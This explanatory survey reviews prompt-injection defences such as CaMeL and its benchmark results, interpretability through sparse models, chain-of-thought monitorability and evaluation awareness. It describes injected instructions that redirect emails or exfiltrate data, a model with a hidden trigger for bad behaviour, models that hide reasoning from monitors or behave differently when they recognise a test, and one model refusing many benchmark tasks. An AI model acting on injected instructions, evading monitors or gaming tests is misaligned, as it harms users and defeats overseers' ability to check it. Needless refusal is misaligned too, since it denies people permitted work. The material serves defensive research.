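A recording covers only one run of an agent, which may act differently on the next run because of something it reads. Some designers limit this variation by making the agent write its whole plan before it reads any outside data. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, stops nearly all the attacks in a standard benchmark, and engineers can check its plans before it runs them. But in 2026 tests, two models completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, though some newer models lost much less.

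### One request, two models

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, and nothing reliably stops it from following instructions in a document. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, such as an instruction to forward all the user's email to a stranger.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add another model to detect them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects that a detector with a 99% success rate is useless for security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 69 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

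In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into a planner, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which processes text from outside and has no tools. The planner never receives the outside text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL.

In their main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

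```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. The address is therefore labeled as coming from the notes, which other people may have edited. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call. Here the policy might allow the email if the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, and otherwise ask the user.

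Suppose an attacker has added two instructions to the notes, one to delete the user's files and one to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The first has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files. The second may fool the quarantined model, in which case Willison's original design would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter stops before sending it, because the address came from the notes and is not on the list.

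### What the interpreter can guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the plan, and that every call passes its policy. The second guarantee protects only against what the policy checks for. In the example, the attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name, so that Bob receives a salary list. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this, but one that also checks who may read the document would stop it. Neither guarantee prevents an attacker from putting false statements into a summary the user asked for.

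If the program contains a branch, untrusted text may determine which path it takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a failure of the guarantee, because the planner wrote both branches.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a gap in the interpreter itself. Suppose a program addresses a reply to the user's manager, but switches to the manager's deputy if an email says the manager is away. If the email doesn't say so, the address keeps its "trusted" label, even though the email's text helped determine it.

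CaMeL also depends on people to write its policies and keep them up to date, and Willison warns that users who must approve many actions may start to approve everything. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if the user pastes in text that contains an attack.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Any text an ordinary agent reads can change its next action, so a tester has to guess which texts attackers will write. Because CaMeL's planner receives only the request and descriptions of the tools, a tester can obtain the complete plan without writing any attack. To test the policies, the tester can replace the quarantined model's answer with an attacker's address and see whether the email goes out. This improves controllability, because the tester doesn't have to find a text that fools the model.

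The plan is also a program that other software can analyse. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a September paper, add a check between planning and execution:

1. Their software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them.
2. It labels each point with the tool called there, the tools called earlier, and whether each input comes from a trusted source.
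3. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the map, tests the plan against rules written in temporal logic.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and writes a new plan.

In one example, the plan reads a message channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the messages, and sends a direct message to that address. The map has five states in a row: the start, the three calls and the end. The rule is

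AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". The address comes from the quarantined model, so the rule fails at the third call, and the system rejects the plan before any tool has run.

Temporal logic can also require something to happen. In a simulated security team, an agent that opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it on:

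AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate))

AF means "at some point on every path". CaMeL's ordinary policies cannot enforce this rule because they check each call as it happens, so they cannot detect that a required call is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this setting and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result does not show how often real plans would break them.

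Some checks have to wait until the plan runs. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The other six depend on facts such as who can open a shared file when the plan runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that every condition could go either way and every loop could repeat any number of times. This keeps the map finite, but the system may reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a simpler language that has bounded loops, because features such as Python's error handling make plans hard to analyse in advance.

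A plan can obey every security rule and still not do what the user asked. CaMeLoT provides a partial test oracle for such failures by having a model extract requirements from the request, such as "update the password only after checking the transactions". The model fills in fixed templates, which ordinary code translates into logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. An error in the extracted requirements could make the system reject a good plan or accept an incomplete one.

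### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo's tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Attacks appear in the emails, web pages and files that the agent reads. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with and without CaMeL. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

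| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 38.0 | 47.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0 | 40.4 | 28.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 0.0 |

Nobody was available in these tests to approve an action that CaMeL had blocked, so an assistant with an attentive user might complete more tasks. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared CaMeL's published GPT-4o result of 53.6% with the 83.0% from their own run without a defence.

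CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent and also uses more compute. Hempel and colleagues cite its developers' figures of about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and their results show where tasks go wrong. The counts below come from their comparison of CaMeL with CaMeLoT.

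| Suite | Tasks | Completed | Blocked by a policy | Plan did not do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

They did not report results for Haiku without CaMeL, so the model itself may have caused some of the failures in the last column. CaMeL's policies clearly caused the blocked tasks, most of which involve banking or Slack. In one Slack task, the user wants the agent to invite Dora, whose email address is on her website. A strict policy cannot distinguish her address from one that an attacker put there.

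Garby and colleagues found similar completion rates of 18 out of 48 banking runs and 7 out of 21 Slack tasks. They also cite another system with comparable rules that completed 15 of the Slack tasks with the rules off and 8 with them on.

Even a simple restriction on the action space can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small banking test in which the agent could send money only to known payees. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the list excluded a legitimate payment to someone new. One of the two models had resisted every attack without the list, so for that model the restriction only reduced task completion on this test.

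AgentDojo measures these losses better than it measures security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise its attacks as weak. They tested a much simpler defence, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. No attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of tasks. That defence guarantees nothing against new kinds of attack, yet its security score is as good as CaMeL's, so the case for CaMeL rests mainly on its design.

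### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL lowers the task completion rate even when no policies block the agent's actions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it this way, most failures came from fixing the plan too early. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice says that the account number is on the supplier's website. An ordinary agent would open the website, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner included that step.

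The planner also has to write code that handles each tool's results before it receives any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of every tool's output format. In some runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or period, and the fixed program continued without detecting the substitution.

Longer plans can cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole program at the start, with loops and branches, and the program repeatedly checks the screen against a guess about what is there, then acts. But each added branch gives an attacker who controls part of the screen another path to steer the program into.

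For some requests, the planner can plan almost nothing before reading the untrusted data. If a user writes "do the tasks in my manager's email", the actions depend entirely on the email. A program that could call any tool based on the email's contents would complete the request, but it would also follow the instructions of an attacker who altered the email.

### What stricter and looser designs forbid

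CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What the agent can do | What the pattern forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Match a request to one of a fixed set of actions | Seeing the results of those actions |
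| Plan-then-execute | List its tool calls, then fill in details as it reads | Adding or changing calls after reading |
| Map-reduce | Send one isolated model to read each document | Letting one document affect how the agent reads another |
| Dual LLM | Plan with placeholders that stand for outside text | Showing outside text to the planner, or giving tools to the quarantined model |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Changing the program once it has started |
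| Context-minimisation | Turn a request into a query, then answer from the results | Letting the request's wording influence the final answer |

CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels and policies. Context-minimisation is meant to stop a different attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of the patterns by applying them to an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files. With full access to the computer's command line, the assistant could do every task, but it might also delete many files by mistake, even without an attack. An action-selector would be immune to attacks hidden in files because it never reads the files, but programmers would have to write each command in advance, and the assistant could no longer judge what a file is about.

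With plan-then-execute, the assistant might commit to using only "find" and "move", but instructions in a malicious file could still make it find private documents and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce prevents this by having a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no, for example to whether the file concerns tax. The worst a malicious file can then do is end up in the wrong folder. Testers can also try both answers for a file without inventing an attack.

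An action-selector is the easiest of these to test because, like the aircraft system with five advisories, it can only choose from a short, fixed list. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to the customer's last order, the password settings or the payment settings. Engineers can examine all three actions in full, although the chatbot may still pick the wrong one.

How much capability an agent loses by fixing its plan depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, the completion rate was highest on Workspace, the AgentDojo suite closest to that job. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another.

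### When agents give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gives instructions to a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked it to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

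The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats the coordinator's whole request as trusted user input, so it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, connects agents through one channel for instructions and another for data that never reaches the receiving planner. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL.

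The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each model completed with CaMeL's policies off. AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which sensors could detect that a compressor is overheating.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
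| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, possibly because the benchmark's simulated settings resemble an attack, so its figures cover only the other 45. Most figures in the table have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points.

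### Will better planners remove the cost?

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss from using CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve. On MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by 40 points and GPT-5.5's by only 13. But the trend is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 had the best score without CaMeL but lost 21 points with it, more than GPT-4.1 did.

Even without CaMeL, the newer models were also harder to attack. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and it could be higher for attacks unlike those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every leading model.

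*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains why planning ahead may remain difficult. Users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest as they work. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs change with the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that takes in new instructions to a web browser that loads new code from a page, and want similar limits on what the new instructions can do.

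AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, tests this kind of work. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison because it fixes its program before the task begins. Progent, a less rigid system, uses a model to derive rules for tool use from the request. Without an attack, it completed 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for an agent with no defence.

Hempel and colleagues' own system, Kairos, lets the agent choose its actions as it goes but holds back any action that uses information from an untrusted source, for example by writing a file to a temporary copy. The agent continues, and another model then reviews what has happened and decides whether to release the action. Kairos completed 51.7% of the AgentDyn tasks and reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it completed 85.1% of tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL, but 2.7% of attacks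 succeeded, compared with 0.2% for CaMeL.

With Kairos, however, testers have no complete plan to check before the agent starts, and attackers may be able to manipulate the reviewing model. In a test where the attacker rewrote each failed attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When Hempel and colleagues removed the reviewing model and had Kairos refuse every doubtful action, the completion rate on AgentDojo fell to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's.

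Better planners should therefore keep reducing the losses on tasks where the request largely determines the actions, as GPT-5.5's results on AssetOpsBench suggest. They cannot help much when the agent has to take its instructions from what it reads, because CaMeL is designed to prevent that. For such work, a designer can ask the user to approve a new plan after each discovery, but this brings back the problem of users tiring of approvals. The alternative is to accept a system like Kairos, whose judgement people can test only by sampling.

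## Language models built so that their working can be read

A tester can see from CaMeL's plans what an agent will do, but not how the model arrived at the plan. Developers can look up every number inside the model but rarely know what the numbers mean. To make models easier to understand, some researchers train them with so few internal connections that people can trace them, which works in small models but multiplies the compute needed for training. Others rely on models that reason in written text, which people or other models can read. This takes far less compute, but the text can leave out what determined the answer.

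### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) are nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A tester who sees that such a neuron is active can't tell from that which concept is present. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

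In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were zero. They began with a dense network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which limited training to simple arrangements of connections.

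The models learned from Python code, and the team wrote 20 small tasks for them. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The team then looked for the circuit behind each task, which is the smallest set of neurons and connections that can perform it. The search works as follows:

1. Give every node (a neuron or a channel that carries information between layers) an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input.
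2. Train the switches, but not the weights, with one penalty for mistakes on the task and another for each node left on.
3. Keep the smallest set of nodes whose average loss on the task is no more than 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

A circuit that passes is sufficient for the task, because it works with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and performance became much worse. The second test matters because a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, either of which could be sufficient alone.

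### Reading a circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head, which copies information from one place in the text to another, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
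3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
4. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The team found a fault in the model by studying a second circuit, which decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.1, so the model closes only one bracket.

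Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then produced it in the full model by making the list longer. They also put unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment, which made the model close a simple list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. The circuit showed which kind of list to try, though a tester who couldn't see inside the model might still have found the fault by trying many lists.

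### Modularity inside the network

A network is modular if its neurons fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Engineers decide in advance what each module of a driverless car does, but a network's groups have to emerge during training, and someone must then find out what each one does. If such groups do emerge, a tester can study one at a time, or disable one responsible for unwanted behaviour and check what else changes.

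Sparse training makes a language model's workings easier to read. Circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same training loss. But connection counts for the three circuits studied by hand show that the circuits still connect to the rest of the network.

| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
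| Close a string | 4 | 41 |
| Track the type of a variable | 7 | 100 |
| Count open brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 from parts omitted from the simplified account |

Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they are less hopeful about the other two circuits. Needing to know the task in advance limits what a tester can discover, because the most worrying behaviour may be one that nobody thought to write a task for.

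In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine one weight at a time, so they don't have to choose tasks. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change in a large body of text. A language model then proposes a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To check the rule on new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not.

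Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, those places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it scores 80%, which meets the 75% minimum. Because a rule that covered all the text would explain nothing, the rule must also apply to no more than half of it.

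Short rules reliably described when a weight matters for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another team's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training thus made individual weights much easier to explain, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short rule. The rules also don't describe what a weight does when it matters.

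### Circuits that misstate what the model does

A readable circuit is useful to testers only if the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and some did on a third. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search had apparently built a mechanism from parts that the model used for other things.

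In another test, sentences mention two people, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, but it will then fail whenever both people have the same gender. Many of the circuits he found did this. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

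Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. He also froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, he needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. A tester should therefore use a circuit to find cases where the full model might fail, as with the long lists, and then check those cases on the full model.

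### The price of sparse weights

At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the OpenAI models less capable and their circuits smaller. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant also shrank the circuits but made the models more capable, so a developer can recover capability by using a larger model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run.

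Much of the waste comes from the hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so the fast units mostly multiply by zero. A program can skip the zeros by using the slower units, but the team found that this helps only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. It helps less in training, because the program must keep checking whether any of the zero weights should become nonzero again.

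These models are far less capable than frontier models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. They aim instead for a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the method's main limitations.

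They have also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, and trained "bridges" that translate each model's internal state into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect.

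*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs much less computation. It leaves the weights dense but restricts what passes between parts of the network. Before each block of neurons, the network must represent its current state using a small selection of features from a huge, fixed list. The block receives only that selection, so nothing outside the list can influence it. Storing such a list at every layer would take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature from its number in the list when needed.

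At 1.3 billion parameters, this model needed 20 billion tokens of training text to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took about 8 times as long in total. A model of about 200 million parameters needed 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.47 times as long to process each one, so its training took about 14 times as long. Mack and colleagues therefore estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as long.

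This design gives up less capability, but it also makes less of the model's working readable. The restriction does not cover attention, which performs much of the computation in the circuits described above. In an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features, this model scored 0.80, while features extracted from a dense model after training scored 0.86 and 0.89. The design guarantees that the listed features are the ones the blocks use, but not that people can understand them. Both the restricted model and its dense counterpart were also weak, scoring 38.5% and 37.0% on HellaSwag, a four-option test on which guessing would give 25%.

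### Could transparency be almost free?

Before these measurements, some AI safety researchers hoped that developers could train networks to be transparent with little or no loss of performance. Large networks can reach about the same performance with many different sets of weights. If some of those sets are easy to understand, a small extra penalty during training might steer the network towards one. Developers could then examine a model for dangerous abilities or aims before giving it any chance to act on them.

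Sceptics replied that many good solutions could exist without any of them being readable, and that the early successes involved simple tasks. They also argued that if larger networks have more parts, the work of understanding them grows at least as fast as the number of parts, and faster if the parts interact. A system more capable than people, they added, might use concepts for which people have no words. The optimists answered that few people had yet tried, and that engineers understand other complex machines by studying one layer of components at a time.

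The results so far mostly support the sceptics when the aim is to read a whole network. Even the cheaper of the two designs multiplies the cost of training by about ten. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand also took a researcher about a day, and at that rate 10,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person 40 years. Automated methods such as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's could remove most of this labour, but they would not help with weights that have no simple explanation.

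Results have been more encouraging for parts of a network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse in trained models with no loss of performance on the original training task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a moderate increase in width can compensate for allowing very few neurons in each block to be active at once. Some transparency may even come without any special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary models describe the model's computation as sparsely as features extracted by a separate program, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

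### Reasoning in text or in vectors

Testers can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering, without changing the model's weights. A second model, called a monitor, can flag signs of cheating or deception in the chain of thought.

Writing also restricts the model because at each step it has to reduce its internal state to a single token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector (a list of numbers) with 4,000 entries of 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. Some designers therefore let the model feed vectors back into itself instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as giving up a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency.

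Testers can still examine the vectors. The same paper cites an experiment on a model that reasons in vectors and had a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the vectors, detected the bad reasoning even when the model's final output looked harmless. But testers have to train each probe for a particular kind of misbehaviour, whereas someone reading written reasoning may notice a problem that nobody expected. Other methods translate the vectors back into words, but the translation can be wrong.

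Looped models run the same layers several times before producing each token. They are a compromise because they still write their reasoning but can do more of the work before writing anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 experiment in which deep models of a related kind were less robustly monitorable than ordinary reasoning models.

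### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This depends on both the model and the monitor. The company built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** testers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
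- **Process:** experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems a proof could use, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome:** testers measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, on a test called Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect a model telling users what they want to hear.

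Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Leading models scored high on both. The ratings describe a model's normal behaviour and do not show what would happen if it tried to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance on that point, since it is harder for a model to hide something in written reasoning it cannot easily control.

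### Paying for readable reasoning with compute

Larger models do more calculation for each token they write, so more of their reasoning can happen inside the network. To measure this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold and ran each with different amounts of written reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

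OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra compute or lost performance that results from this choice. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 10 billion needs 20,000 tokens. The compute for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model needs a tenth as much per token but twice as much in total. The extra compute is the tax at equal performance. If the developer instead used that extra compute to let the larger model reason for longer, the larger model would do slightly better than the smaller one but be harder to monitor. The difference in performance is the tax at equal compute.

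OpenAI describes the capability loss at equal compute as small, and gives examples of the extra compute rather than a general multiple. The evidence has gaps. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model's monitorability differed noticeably from that of the others. It measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the time users wait for longer answers.

A developer can also add a check only when there is reason for suspicion. After the model answers, the tester asks a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and the monitor reads the reasoning that the model writes in reply. Reading this reasoning improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the model's final reply to the follow-up question helped less.

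### Keeping the reasoning readable

Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning less informative, because the model might learn to leave out any reasoning that tends to precede a low reward. OpenAI found no significant decline in monitorability over two large training runs, and it rose in the early stages. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise monitorability, but that allowing longer texts during training may reduce the gain even when it improves performance. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder tasks, where people most need help checking an answer.

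*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes making monitorability an explicit goal of later training. Developers also need to notice if monitorability falls. In April 2026, OpenAI released part of its evaluation suite for others to use and added results to its published reports on several models, including GPT-5.4. The company warns that such tests may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

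Written reasoning can also omit what determined the answer. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might discuss income and debts even though it based its decision on the applicant's postcode. Researchers had hoped this would happen mainly on easy tasks, where the model can reach its answer without writing anything and then add a justification. On a task too hard to do without writing, the important steps would have to appear in the text.

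*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens that hope by reporting cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to do the task, but the reasoning did not reveal which factors had influenced the answer. The cause is unknown, and the experiments did not measure how necessary written reasoning is for dangerous behaviour. A model could also get a perfect score on the paper's measure of monitorability by naming every factor in the application as an influence.

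## Testing language models under the conditions of real use

Most of the tests described so far assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. A language model may break this assumption because it can often detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI has made its tests more like real use by having new models answer real past conversations, which does not reduce the released model's capability. But a realistic test can cause real harm if developers fail to isolate it, as Anthropic found in 2026, and the most dangerous situations may be too expensive to imitate.

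### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. It distorts the result only if the model then acts differently, so *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Amazon's engineers distrust backup modes because they run too rarely to reveal their faults. A model that is aware but not invariant poses a similar problem, because testers rarely see how it behaves with users.

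The rule of three shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose that a model recognises a share q of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails with probability p whenever it does not suspect a test. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p rises from 3/n to

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − q))

With 300 clean tests, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.8% if the model recognises 43% of them as tests. If it recognises 99%, the formula gives 100%, so the tests rule out almost nothing.

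According to cheema, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A transcript counted only if it scored at least 6, meaning the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

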